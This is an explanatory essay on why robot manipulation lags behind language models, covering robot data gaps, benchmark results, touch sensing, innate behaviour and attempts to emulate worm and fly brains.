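Simulation works well for robots that walk, fly or do backflips, but Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, calls it "notoriously unreliable" for handling objects in *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025). Handling depends on tiny deformations and on friction that varies with microscopic features of a surface. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water, whereas a walking robot that misplaces its foot by a centimetre can correct itself with the next step.

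Walking is also easier to simulate than handling objects, because the robot's body stays the same between attempts while objects such as cups vary. One reward function covers most walking, but every handling task needs its own. Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild AI, gives a similar explanation in Lichtenberg (2026), *Robots are really advancing because they’re learning to think for themselves*. He says a robot doing a backflip mainly has to control its own body in free space, whereas one picking up a glass has to keep correcting its movements by sight.

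More computing power can partly make up for inaccurate simulation of contact. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand entirely in simulation, with heavily randomised physics, to solve a Rubik's cube. The real hand solved the hardest scrambles 20 percent of the time and easier ones 60 percent of the time. This was impressive for a hand with five jointed fingers, but it took the equivalent of about 13,000 years of practice with a single object.

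### Learning to handle objects from people

In the leading method for teaching robots to handle objects, a person first operates the robot by remote control. The operator might put a mug on a coaster a hundred times from slightly different positions. The robot records its camera images, its joint angles and the operator's commands, and someone adds a written instruction. Developers then take a network that has already learned from the Web how pictures and words relate, and train it to output the operator's next movements from the images and the instruction. This produces a vision-language-action model.

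The simplest loss function for imitating human operators would be the squared difference between the predicted and recorded movements. But if half the operators reached around the left side of a milk jug and half around the right, the prediction with the lowest loss is the average of the two paths, which goes straight into the jug. Many models therefore start with random numbers and adjust them in several steps until they resemble one of the recorded movements, so the robot reaches around one side. These models usually output a short sequence of movements at a time, such as the next second's.

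Many of these systems use a large, slow network to interpret the images and the instruction, and a small, fast one to choose the movements. Figure, a company that makes humanoid robots, said in 2025 that the slow network in its Helix system had 7 billion parameters and ran seven to nine times a second, while the fast one had 80 million and ran 200 times a second. In the cup example, the slow network would find the cup and select the handle as the place to grip, and the fast one would guide the fingers.

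This division reduces the compute needed to run the robot. Suppose a network with 3 billion parameters reads three camera images, totalling about 800 pieces. At two operations per parameter for each piece, this takes about $5 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP, or 0.06 seconds on the RTX 4090 that Byrnes considered, if the card ran at its full advertised speed. A network 100 times larger would take six seconds. So enlarging the network to improve its judgement also slows the robot's reactions, unless the robot gets faster chips.

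Copying people has another weakness. The recordings mostly show what to do in positions that a skilled operator reached. Suppose the robot makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ at each step, and that a mistake takes it into a position that no recording covers, where everything it does is wrong. If mistakes are rare, the expected number of wrong steps in a task of $T$ steps is about

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon\,(T-t) \approx \frac{\epsilon T^2}{2}.$$

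With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, this comes to 5 wrong steps, against 0.1 for a robot that recovers at once. The first figure is a worst case, and it quadruples when the task is twice as long. Operators can reduce these errors by recording demonstrations of how to recover, for example after knocking the cup sideways. Robots trained in simulation have less trouble because they have already fallen in thousands of ways and practised recovering.

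For handling objects, developers use compute mainly to train the network on pictures and text from the Web, which are plentiful, and on robot recordings, which are scarce. With more compute, the network can learn more from the same recordings, but somebody still has to operate the robot to make new ones.

### The 100,000-year gap

Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. A rough calculation for text alone gives a similar figure. Language models in 2024 were commonly trained on 15 trillion word-pieces, or about 11 trillion words, which would take nearly 90,000 years to read at 240 words a minute without stopping. The largest set of robot recordings Goldberg knew of in 2025 contained about one year of data, which companies had collected in under a year. At that rate, he concludes, robots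 would need 100,000 years to get as much data as ChatGPT.

Goldberg doesn't expect it to take that long, and uses the figure to show the size of the problem. The figure assumes that robots need as many hours of data as language models, and that an hour of moving a towel is worth an hour of reading, though nobody has measured how the two compare. In an interview with The Robot Report, *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he argues that robots will need much more data than language models because their task is more complex. They might instead need less, because they start with a network that has already learned from the Web what a cup is.

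The figure also assumes a constant rate of collection, which is the easiest assumption to reject. If companies collected one year of data in the first year and doubled the amount every year, they would have $2^n - 1$ years of data after $n$ years, and would pass 100,000 in the seventeenth year. The rate is already rising. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, January 2026) reports using about 20,000 hours (2.3 years) of recordings from nine kinds of two-armed robot. Generalist AI, a robotics company, said in November 2025 that it had 270,000 hours (about 31 years). If that is right, the gap had already shrunk from a factor of 100,000 to about 3,000.

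Much of the rest could be bought. A hundred thousand years is about 880 million hours, or one year's work for 440,000 people. At $20 an hour, their wages would come to about $18 billion, not counting the cost of the robots. The largest technology companies could afford that, and might pay it if they were confident it would work.

*How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, an essay on a robotics blog, reaches an even more optimistic result. It assumes that a robot needs 2 trillion useful pieces of data, as many as the word-pieces in the training text of Meta's Llama 2, and collects ten a second. That would take one robot over 6,000 years of uninterrupted work, which the essay raises to 70,000 years because much of a robot's time yields nothing useful. It then supposes that a fleet has 1,000 robots, and that simulation and videos of people each reduce the need for robot data tenfold:

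$$\frac{70{,}000}{1{,}000 \times 10 \times 10} = 0.7\ \text{years}$$

The essay estimates the cost at around a billion dollars. Money is enough to get the thousand robots, but the two factors of ten hold only if simulation and video teach different things and together teach what a robot needs to know. The essay acknowledges that this may be false if the hard part is the contact between gripper and object, which neither source captures well. Without the two factors, the same fleet would need 70 years. A reader also asked whether data from one type of robot would help another, since different hands have to pick up the same cup in different ways.

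Goldberg estimates that YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, and much of it shows people cooking or folding clothes. These flat images are of limited use for learning motor control because they don't show a finger's exact position in three dimensions or how hard it pressed.

Goldberg's own solution is to sell robots that already do something useful and record what they do. His company, Ambi Robotics, makes parcel-sorting robots, which sorted more than 100 million parcels over four years and together recorded 22 years of data. Engineers made them reliable enough to sell by combining learning with older methods based on geometry and physics, though each robot still drops a parcel a few times an hour and people have to help. Pathak also expects the company that deploys its robots first to win, because working robots produce the data that improves them. But Ambi's data comes from sorting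 parcels, so it isn't clear how far it would help a robot with kitchen tasks such as making coffee.

### How success grows with data

The best public measurement of how robots' handling of objects improves with more data covers only single tasks. In 2024 Fanqi Lin, Yingdong Hu and colleagues at Tsinghua University collected over 40,000 demonstrations and ran more than 15,000 tests on real robots. Performance in new places and with new objects improved roughly as a power law in the number of different places and objects in the training data. Extra demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping. Four people collected enough data in one afternoon for about 90 percent success on each of two tasks in places the robot had never seen.

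This supports people who expect scale to work, because language models showed the same kind of regularity. Generalist AI says it has also found a power law across many tasks, but the company was measuring its own models. Power laws also make high reliability hard to reach. If ten times as many training environments halved the failure rate (an invented figure), going from one failure in ten to one in a thousand would take about four million times as many environments. A robot that drops one cup in ten isn't much use in a kitchen, because it can't undo a drop the way a language model can redraft a sentence.

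### What robots could do in 2026

Companies' videos of robots folding shirts and loading dishwashers don't show how often the robots failed. Even honest tests can mislead. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie et al., 2025) found that the success rate for one task and one model could change from 0 to 100 percent between runs. When people who had built a model reset the objects between attempts, they tended to put them where the robot had succeeded before. The researchers solved this by laying a reference photograph over the live camera picture, so that testers could put every object back in the same place.

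Five models were tested on 30 tasks at or around a table. The best was a version of $\pi_{0.5}$, a model from the company Physical Intelligence. After training on recordings of the tasks, it succeeded 43 percent of the time. Another version, which student volunteers had trained as a generalist, succeeded 18 percent of the time.

The largest test so far took place in September and October 2026. In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five vision-language-action models on four kinds of robot, in places such as homes, offices and factories. In one part, they trained each model on the same 100 demonstrations of a task and then gave it 25 attempts, with the same kind of robot in the same place. Each robot had five tasks.

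| Robot | Attempts per model | Best model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SO-101, a cheap single arm | 125 | GR00T N1.7 | 82.4% |
| Franka, a research arm | 125 | $\pi_{0.5}$ | 84.0% |
| YAM, a pair of arms | 125 | $\pi_{0.5}$ | 93.6% |
| Unitree G1, a humanoid | 125 | none | 0% |

In one task, the Franka arm had to put a mug on a coaster. $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in all 25 attempts, Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 in three, and a model called G0.5 in none. In his interview a year earlier, Goldberg had said that no robot could pick up a wine glass. A mug is sturdier, but at least one model can now handle a familiar mug in a familiar place fairly reliably. Its perfect score is still consistent with a true success rate as low as 89 percent.

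Much of the gap between the scores of 84 and 94 percent and those in the test by Yakefu and colleagues comes from differences in tasks, robots and procedures. The best model in that test was also a version of $\pi_{0.5}$, so the gap doesn't show that robots have improved since then.

In the other part of the test, Nguyen and colleagues gave the models no training on the tasks. Local testers made up a task with whatever objects were at hand, and two models attempted it one after the other without the tester knowing which was which. In 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, no model succeeded more than 13 percent of the time in any category of task. Success was 31 percent on the tasks that testers rated easiest and 0.4 percent on the hardest. MolmoAct2 did best among the five robot models. It was built by the Allen Institute for AI, where two of Nguyen's co-authors work, so the test wasn't completely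 independent, though hiding the models' identities from testers reduced the risk of bias.

Nguyen and colleagues also let three general AI models control the robots: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. In 901 comparisons with specialised robot models, the general models got further in 394, the specialised ones in 265, and the rest were ties. This is the best evidence in the test for people who believe in scale. Models that learned mostly from text and pictures handled strange objects about as well as models trained on thousands of hours of robot recordings, though both kinds still failed at most tasks.

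None of the models tested in *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense (2026)* succeeded more than 30 percent of the time on any task. Success fell below 20 percent when the target object was partly hidden or covered, and to zero when it was inside something else. A robot that can pick up a cup from an empty table may therefore be unable to get one out of a cupboard. Models with very different designs failed in much the same ways, which suggests that the cause is something they share, such as the kind of data they learn from.

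*Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies (2026)* reports that moving the camera, the robot or the object usually hurts a robot policy's performance more than changing the lighting or the background. This fits the idea that the models have learned what a cup looks like better than how to reach one from a new angle.

Simulated tests give a less consistent picture. The model in *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling (2026)* scored 97.9 percent on LIBERO, a widely used benchmark, and 50.0 percent on another, RoboCasa. Tests on real robots also cover sensor noise, contact and control delays, as *X2Real (2026)* points out, but they are slow, which limits repetition. *VLA-REPLICA (2026)* reports over 800 attempts with seven models, but each model tried each variant of a task only once. In its tests, an older imitation method, ACT, failed all five attempts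 to put a bowl on a coaster in the familiar version of the task and succeeded in one of five in the altered version. These numbers are too small to show which version is harder.

### Whether robots need a sense of touch

Figure and Tesla both said in 2025 that they would train humanoids on videos of people at work. Rodney Brooks believes that they are collecting the wrong data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he argued that learning from huge amounts of data succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers already knew how to record them. Telephone engineers had worked out which parts of a sound a listener needs, and writing had long let people communicate with distant readers. Nobody has developed an equivalent way to record, store and replay touch.

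A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, around 1,000 of them in each fingertip. Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match out of a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long.

The experiment shows that touch matters, but not that handling is impossible without it, since the woman did eventually light the match. However, she could still feel forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand, and she had learned to use matches with normal fingers. $\pi_{0.5}$ learned to put a mug on a coaster from a robot with three cameras and no tactile skin. *The sample efficiency black hole*, an essay on Patel's site, says that a person can learn to operate almost any robot arm or humanoid by remote control within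 hours. The operator usually feels little or nothing of what the robot touches, so a good enough mind can do a lot with existing robots and cameras.

Brooks's argument is strongest for tasks that even a skilled operator can't do by remote control, such as fastening a small button or striking a match. A network that copies the operator can't learn these, however large it is, because there is no successful recording to copy. Brooks mentions one attempt by Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT to collect better data, in which a person wears a glove attached to a robot hand with touch sensors. He also thinks it is wrong to learn a rule that maps current sensations to the next movement, because people follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. Using a slow network for plans and a fast one for movements partly follows this approach, but the fast network still receives no touch data.

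Brooks calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to replace human manual workers within decades. His company sells warehouse robots on wheels, so he has a commercial interest here, and Pathak and his investors have one on the other side. Gill Pratt, who ran an American competition for disaster robots, takes a position between them. In *IEEE Spectrum* in April 2026, he described the progress as real but saw data as the bottleneck.

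In November 2026, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, predicted that by 2027 AI would be able to control robots to do simple physical tasks, like folding laundry, at roughly human speed (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil isn't an extreme optimist, since his median date for the automation of all work is 2040 and he gives only about a 20 percent chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029.

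Choosing laundry makes such a forecast more likely to come true. The roboticist Benjie Holson, quoted by Brooks, explains that a robot can fold a towel with a hand that only opens and closes, a precision of one to three centimetres and no sense of touch. The robot can see how well it is gripping, and a dropped towel doesn't break. Holson's harder version is to hang up a man's shirt that starts with one sleeve inside out, and fasten at least one button. Erdil could easily be right about towels in a tidy room and Brooks about the shirt. In the test by Nguyen and colleagues, $\pi_{0.5}$ put a towel in a basket in 24 of 25 attempts after training, but no model succeeded in more than 13 percent of attempts with soft objects when the task was new.

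### Which obstacles compute can remove

More compute would improve simulation. A simulator could model a fingertip as thousands of small elastic pieces instead of a rigid block, and run many more variations of the physics for each cup. It couldn't measure the friction of a particular wet cup, but a policy trained with every plausible friction may not need that value in advance. OpenAI's robot hand shows that this approach can work in principle. A thousand times as much training might extend it from a single cube to many household objects, though nobody has shown this.

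Compute could also improve world models, networks that learn to predict what the robot's cameras will see after a given movement. A robot could then practise inside the prediction without anyone having to write a simulator. World models can learn from ordinary video, so compute could be used on more than the scarce robot recordings. The newest robot models combine such predictions with the choice of movements, but this hasn't solved the problem yet. One of them, DreamZero, was among the models that stayed at or below 30 percent in *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*. A world model that learns only from video may also predict a convincing picture of a hand holding a cup but get the force of the grip wrong.

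Collecting contact data requires touching real objects with something that measures the result. As Goldberg says, eight hours of remote control produce eight hours of recordings. A faster computer doesn't speed up this collection. More robots and better sensors would, but that means spending on equipment and labour rather than computing power.

A robot's response time depends partly on where the computing is done. Faster chips inside the robot would let a larger network react in time to a slipping cup. A data centre helps less, because the images have to travel there and the commands have to travel back. The motors and cameras also limit response time, and faster chips don't speed them up.

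The remaining problems are in hardware. Brooks says that nobody has built jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial use, which is why grippers with two parallel fingers are still the standard after sixty years. Energy storage is also a problem. Burden (2024), a comparison of robots with running animals, reports that a walking robot called Ranger covered 65 kilometres in 31 hours on one charge, using half as much energy per kilogram and kilometre as a person does. But its batteries held only about one-fiftieth as much useful energy per kilogram as animal fat, so a person could have kept walking long after they were empty.

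## Instincts, and what simulated worms and flies show

A foal can walk within hours of birth, while the four-legged robot from ETH Zurich and Nvidia needed the equivalent of nearly two months of practice. A foal can't learn that much in a few hours, so most of its skill must come from its genes.

An instinct is a behaviour, or a readiness to learn one, that an animal gets from its genes rather than from its own experience. Burrowing in deer mice is a fixed behaviour. Closely related species dig burrows of very different length and complexity, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. Birdsong depends on a readiness to learn. An essay in Asterisk describes how a young songbird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times, while its brain compares each attempt with the memory. The bird has to learn the song, but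 it inherits the urge to copy and the means of comparison.

Engineers can train a fixed behaviour in advance and copy it into every robot, as they already do with walking. A readiness to learn is harder to build in, because it requires a learning procedure that picks up the right things quickly once the robot starts work.

### Zador's argument

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, argued in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019) that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and not from clever learning algorithms. He was answering AI researchers who had noticed how few examples children need. One network that answered questions about pictures had trained on more than ten million labelled examples. A child would have to ask a question every three seconds, day and night, for a year to get as many. Many researchers concluded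 that children must use a much better, undiscovered learning algorithm. Zador doubted that even the cleverest algorithm could explain how well young animals function, because they have so little time to learn. Spiders, for example, are born ready to hunt.

He uses two imaginary species to explain why evolution would favour this. One performs at 98 percent of its adult level at birth, while the other starts at 50 percent and takes a month to learn the rest. If both end up equally good, the first will outcompete the second because more of its young survive the first month. Learning is useful when the surroundings change faster than genes can. An animal that eats fruit can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the trees are.

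Built-in structure can also speed up learning. Rats have place cells, neurons that each fire when the animal is in a particular spot. Rat pups form a map of such spots the first time they explore outside the nest, though its contents depend on where they go. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces to other things at first sight, and then learn to tell individuals apart.

The evidence is much better for spiders and mice than for people. Zador calls humans an outlier because they spend so long learning, and only suggests that inherited circuits may help children learn language. He also wrote in 2019 that networks couldn't approach a four-year-old at language or reasoning, and that scaling up the methods of the day seemed unlikely to match even a mouse or a spider. Language models have since made the first claim outdated. The second has held up better, although robots in company videos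 now load dishwashers, which was one of his examples of a task beyond machines.

### What fits in a genome

If so much is built in, the genes have to store it somehow. The human genome has about $3 \times 10^9$ base pairs, the letters of DNA. There are four possible letters, so each takes two bits to record:

$$3 \times 10^{9} \times 2\ \text{bits} = 6 \times 10^{9}\ \text{bits} = 750\ \text{megabytes}.$$

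The brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons and, by Zador's count, $10^{14}$ synapses. To list the wiring, the genome would have to name the target of every synapse, and picking one neuron out of $10^{11}$ takes $\log_2 10^{11} \approx 37$ bits. The full list would take

$$10^{14} \times 37\ \text{bits} = 3.7 \times 10^{15}\ \text{bits},$$

or about 460 terabytes, roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold. (Zador puts the shortfall at six orders of magnitude or more, a slight overstatement on his own figures.) Even a single bit per synapse would need about 17,000 genomes. And the genome also has to build a liver.

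So the genes must store compact rules for growing a brain. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" specifies a grid of any size, and the cortex seems to repeat similar circuits many times. Zador also gives the example of a rule to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules of the game, which is short to state but takes an enormous amount of practice to carry out.

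This last example shows why we can't tell from the arithmetic how much is innate. A small genome might hold clever rules that produce finished behaviour, or it might mostly hold instructions for learning. The essay in Asterisk describes a compromise by Steven Byrnes, who estimated that one gaming card could run a human-level AI. He thinks that the cortex starts out nearly blank, and that evolution put the detailed instructions in older parts of the brain, the hypothalamus and the brainstem. Consistent with this, a 2023 study of the mouse brain found a disproportionate number of the distinct cell types in those older parts.

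In either case, whatever is built into a human brain takes up less space than many video games, so a computer could easily store it. Finding it might be difficult, because Cotra estimates that evolution's search used something like $10^{41}$ FLOP.

### Squeezing a network through a genome

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, including Zador, tested whether a small set of rules can produce a network that works without any training in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024). They started with a network of about 636,000 parameters that recognises handwritten digits, and gave each neuron a ten-bit label, loosely modelled on the molecules that mark the surface of real neurons. A second, much smaller network served as the genome. It takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair builds the large network. In one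 version the genome had 1,973 parameters, 322 times fewer than the network it built.

The researchers trained the large network on some digits, then adjusted the genome to reproduce the improved connections as closely as possible. They rebuilt the large network from the genome and repeated the process 500 times. They did the same with a network that sorts small colour photographs into ten categories. Guessing would score 10 percent on either task.

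| Task | Compression | Score before any training | Ordinary network, fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

The method also worked for the video game BeamRider, where a network kept nearly all of its trained performance after roughly 3,500-fold compression. Training had only doubled the score in that game, though, so there was less improvement to preserve. In a harder test, a simulated cheetah had to run as fast as possible. Ordinary training often taught it to tumble on its head or slide along on its back, which earned as much reward as running. A genome 4.9 times smaller than the cheetah's network produced a cheetah that ran normally from the first attempt. When the researchers made gravity 50 percent stronger, this cheetah also adapted faster than one that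 inherited the full network, because it didn't have to unlearn tumbling or sliding.

These results show that a compact genome can hold real skills. They give less support to Zador's idea that built-in structure makes animals learn faster. On the photographs, the compressed networks started ahead but then improved at the same rate as networks that started from scratch. A genome from the digit task even slightly slowed learning on a new task, recognising clothes. However, the first layers of the photograph network transferred well to pictures of house numbers. A new network reached 50 percent accuracy in about 3.2 passes through the data when its first layer came from the genome, compared with 4.8 when the same layer was copied directly.

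The compression also falls far short of what a human genome would need. Shuvaev and colleagues let each generation's training feed straight back into the genome, which, as they acknowledge, real evolution can't do. The experiments therefore don't show how much computation natural selection would need to find such a genome.

### Pretraining as a substitute for evolution

If evolution did most of an animal's learning, it's unfair to compare a network's training with a child's, because the network starts from random numbers and its training has to do evolution's work as well. Zador makes this point, and suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name as "supervised learning". On this view, a machine gets its instincts from pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns from a large general dataset. The few examples it sees afterwards correspond to what an animal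 experiences in its own lifetime.

The comparison fits walking robots best, because they walk as soon as someone switches them on, rather like foals. A policy with 300,000 parameters takes up about a megabyte, so it would fit in a genome. The comparison also fits the robot model $\pi_{0.5}$ fairly well, because it needed only 100 demonstrations to learn the mug task after pretraining.

Pretraining is a limited substitute for evolution because of what its training data contain. Evolution acted on countless animals with bodies, and the ones that moved badly starved or got eaten. Text and pictures from the Web record very little about forces or balance. Pretraining can therefore replace evolution where people have made records or engineers have a good simulator, but neither exists for handling unfamiliar objects.

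The Web also contains much that evolution never put into anyone's genes, such as French and the workings of batteries, so pretraining is more like evolution and school combined than evolution alone. A model with $10^{12}$ parameters at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, as much as 2,700 human genomes, so it has room for individual facts, while a genome is limited to rules. That may be why such models know so much more than any newborn animal, but it doesn't show that they have inherited an animal's way of learning. Evolution produced both the learning procedure and the signals that direct an animal toward what is worth learning, whereas engineers choose both in pretraining.

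So the fact that networks need far more examples than a child doesn't prove that their learning algorithm is worse. They still lack the experience of living in a body.

### A worm on a phone

Small animals make a useful test, because computing power plainly isn't scarce for them. The worm *C. elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published its wiring diagram in 1986. A simple model might do two operations for each synapse a thousand times a second, which comes to $1.4 \times 10^7$ FLOP/s. The much more careful Hodgkin-Huxley equations need 1.2 million FLOP/s per neuron:

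$$302 \times 1.2 \times 10^{6} \approx 3.6 \times 10^{8}\ \text{FLOP/s}.$$

A modern phone performs about $10^{12}$ FLOP/s, enough to simulate more than 2,000 such worms. Even the Cray-2, one of the fastest supercomputers of 1986, could have run one at full speed.

Forty years later, nobody has a simulated worm that does everything a real one does. *OpenWorm* (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, 2014) describes an international project to build one from its cells upwards. Two of the project's main parts, described in a 2018 overview also called *OpenWorm*, are c302, which models the neurons, and Sibernetic, which models the soft body in liquid or gel. The simulated body crawls and swims in a lifelike way when programmers send suitable patterns of signals to its muscles. That shows the body model is good, but in a real worm the neurons produce those patterns.

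Other groups started with the neurons. *Learning the dynamics of realistic models of C. elegans nervous system* uses a model with all 302 neurons, each divided into several parts. Its designers stimulated touch neurons and checked whether the neurons that biologists associate with crawling became active. They counted strong activity in most of these as crawling, although the model had no body. In *Dynamic Worm*, Shlizerman and Kim (2019) connected 279 neurons to muscles and a body, and got typical worm movements by injecting currents into chosen neurons and pushing on the body.

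The most complete models also include the worm's surroundings. In 2024 Mengdi Zhao and colleagues published BAAIWorm, a model in which a simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive substance much as real worms do. *From small brains to smart machines*, a 2026 review, describes a model of this kind and suggests that such compact circuits could guide robot design. *Innate Orientating Behavior of a Multi-Legged Robot Driven by the Neural Circuits* describes a legged robot steered by simulated worm circuits.

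The missing pieces are mostly measurements. A wiring diagram shows which neurons touch and at how many points, but not how strong each synapse is, how long a signal takes to cross it, or how each neuron responds to its inputs. Neurons also release molecules called neuropeptides, which drift to other cells without passing through a synapse. When researchers recorded how activity spreads through living worms, the wiring diagram alone predicted it poorly. Simulations at this scale need so little computing power that Rohin Shah had good reason to ask why nobody had found the missing values by trial and error, as Neuromorph would.

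### The fly's wiring diagram

The fruit fly has hundreds of times as many neurons as the worm. In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published the complete wiring diagram of an adult fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and over 50 million synapses. They had sliced the brain thinly, photographed it with an electron microscope and traced the neurons by computer. People then spent 33 person-years correcting the first version of the diagram, according to *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026). Computing power still isn't the problem, because simulating the fly's brain with Hodgkin-Huxley neurons would take $1.7 \times 10^{11}$ FLOP/s, which a phone could manage.

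In the same month, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, showed how much they could get from the wiring alone. They treated all 127,400 neurons in their model as identical. The voltage $v$ of each neuron follows

$$T\,\frac{dv}{dt} = g - (v - v_{\text{rest}}),$$

where $g$ is the recent input from other neurons, $v_{\text{rest}}$ is the resting voltage of −52 millivolts, and $T$ is 20 milliseconds. Without input, the voltage drifts back to rest. If it reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and adds to $g$ in every neuron it connects to, in proportion to the number of synapses between them, or subtracts from it if its chemical messenger is inhibitory. They took nearly all the numbers from earlier measurements, and adjusted only the strength of a single synapse.

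When they switched on the model's sugar-tasting neurons, activity spread to a motor neuron called MN9, which helps a real fly extend its proboscis to feed. This happened in every run with the true wiring, but in only 1 of 100 runs when they shuffled the connection strengths. They then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies and compared the results with the model's. The model predicted that 11 types would move the proboscis, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 wouldn't, but 4 of them did.

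The model got 101 of 106 predictions right, which is probably the source of the 95 percent accuracy reported in the news. That is less impressive than it sounds, because predicting "no movement" every time would have been right 92 times. Across all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues tested, the model was right 91 percent of the time, or 84 percent excluding this experiment.

The model also predicted something new, which is a better sign. Earlier work suggested that a group of taste neurons attracts flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed proboscis extension instead, unless the sugar signal was strong. Experiments on real flies confirmed both predictions.

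Every neuron in the model stays silent until something excites it, so inhibiting a neuron has no effect unless something else is exciting it. The model also wrongly predicted that a cell type called Usnea isn't needed for feeding. Further experiments suggested that Usnea uses neuropeptides, which the model leaves out.

### A simulated body and an "uploaded" fly

A brain needs a body to control. In *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion*, Vaxenburg, Siwanowicz and colleagues (2025) built a virtual fruit fly body from microscope images, with 67 parts and 102 ways to move. They used reinforcement learning to train one network to walk and another to fly, rewarding each for matching the movements of real flies on video. The recordings covered only about 64 minutes of walking and 43 seconds of flight. Training took about a billion simulated steps for walking and about 100 million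 for flight. With another network added for vision, the virtual fly could steer over bumps and along a winding trench.

These are ordinary trained networks, not copies of anything in a fly's brain. A second virtual fly, NeuroMechFly, can follow a smell to its source while avoiding obstacles, according to EPFL, the Swiss university that developed it. *Embodied sensorimotor control*, a 2025 review, describes several groups' work on simulated flies that walk, fly and track smells as among the most impressive examples of learning by imitation.

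In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked to pieces of banana, stopped to groom itself and ate, beside a flickering picture of its brain. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* quotes co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross, who called it the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors". Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote that the company had uploaded a fruit fly.

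Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The team joined the brain model of Shiu, who now works at Eon, to NeuroMechFly's body. Every 15 milliseconds, events such as touching sugar activate sensory neurons in the brain model. The program then reads a few neurons that the team selected and translates their activity into commands such as "turn" or "groom". Controllers that had already learned to imitate real flies carry out the movements. The team chose some of the links between brain and body by hand, and calls the visual activity in the video somewhat "decorative". It also says the result doesn't prove that wiring alone is enough to recover everything a fly does.

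Neuroscientists objected to the word "uploaded". In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord, turn commands into leg movements. Eon's fly has none of these neurons. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that the brain model could be replaced by a short script that makes the fly groom if it is dusty, eat if there is sugar, and otherwise walk, and the video would look much the same. A blogger who tried to rebuild the system reports in *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?* that the fly walked because the program directly stimulated a neuron for walking forward, not because it had tasted sugar.

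As a control, Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington replaced the fly's brain with a simulated worm's nervous system, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. The fly walked after reinforcement learning had trained a network to link the worm's neurons to the fly's legs, so walking in such a system doesn't show that the brain model is accurate. The comparison isn't exact, because Eon says it set some of its links by hand, while The Transmitter reports that it used reinforcement learning. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted at the time that Eon hadn't released the part that joins brain and body. Shiu told The Transmitter that it was fair to call the result "not a full blown copy of a fly".

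The missing nerve cord is now less of an obstacle. In September 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reported on a wiring diagram of a male fly that has over 166,000 neurons and includes the nerve cord. Within days, people had posted videos of the fly's brain playing Doom and the rhythm game Beat Saber. Mineault looked for the code behind these demonstrations and found that most don't run the full loop from the senses to movement. Some train a flexible policy on top of the wiring, and that policy could play the game without the wiring's help. The Beat Saber version's creator said that it had learned one track and couldn't play others. Running the whole loop through intact wiring is still a research problem.

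### Copying an animal and matching it

The worm and the fly are good evidence that knowledge can be scarce even when computing power is plentiful. A faster computer couldn't measure synapses, but it could help indirectly by trying millions of guesses at the missing values. Researchers would still need recordings from living animals to tell good guesses from bad ones.

It isn't clear how much of the missing detail matters. A reader of *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* suggested that larger brains may be easier to copy because they depend more on their overall wiring and less on the peculiarities of single neurons. Shiu's model gives some support for this, since it succeeded with identical neurons. Another reader replied that about a microgram of LSD in a human brain changes its behaviour enormously without changing the wiring. Both could be right if a crude copy can reproduce simple reflexes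 but not subtler behaviour.

But someone who wants a machine that finds food doesn't need to copy a worm. A real worm finds food partly by turning more often when the smell gets weaker, and a programmer can write that rule in a few lines. Byrnes made a similar point with his games console. The simulated flies that follow smells and dodge obstacles do so without a fly's brain. The failure to copy *C. elegans* is therefore weak evidence about whether known methods could build something equally capable.

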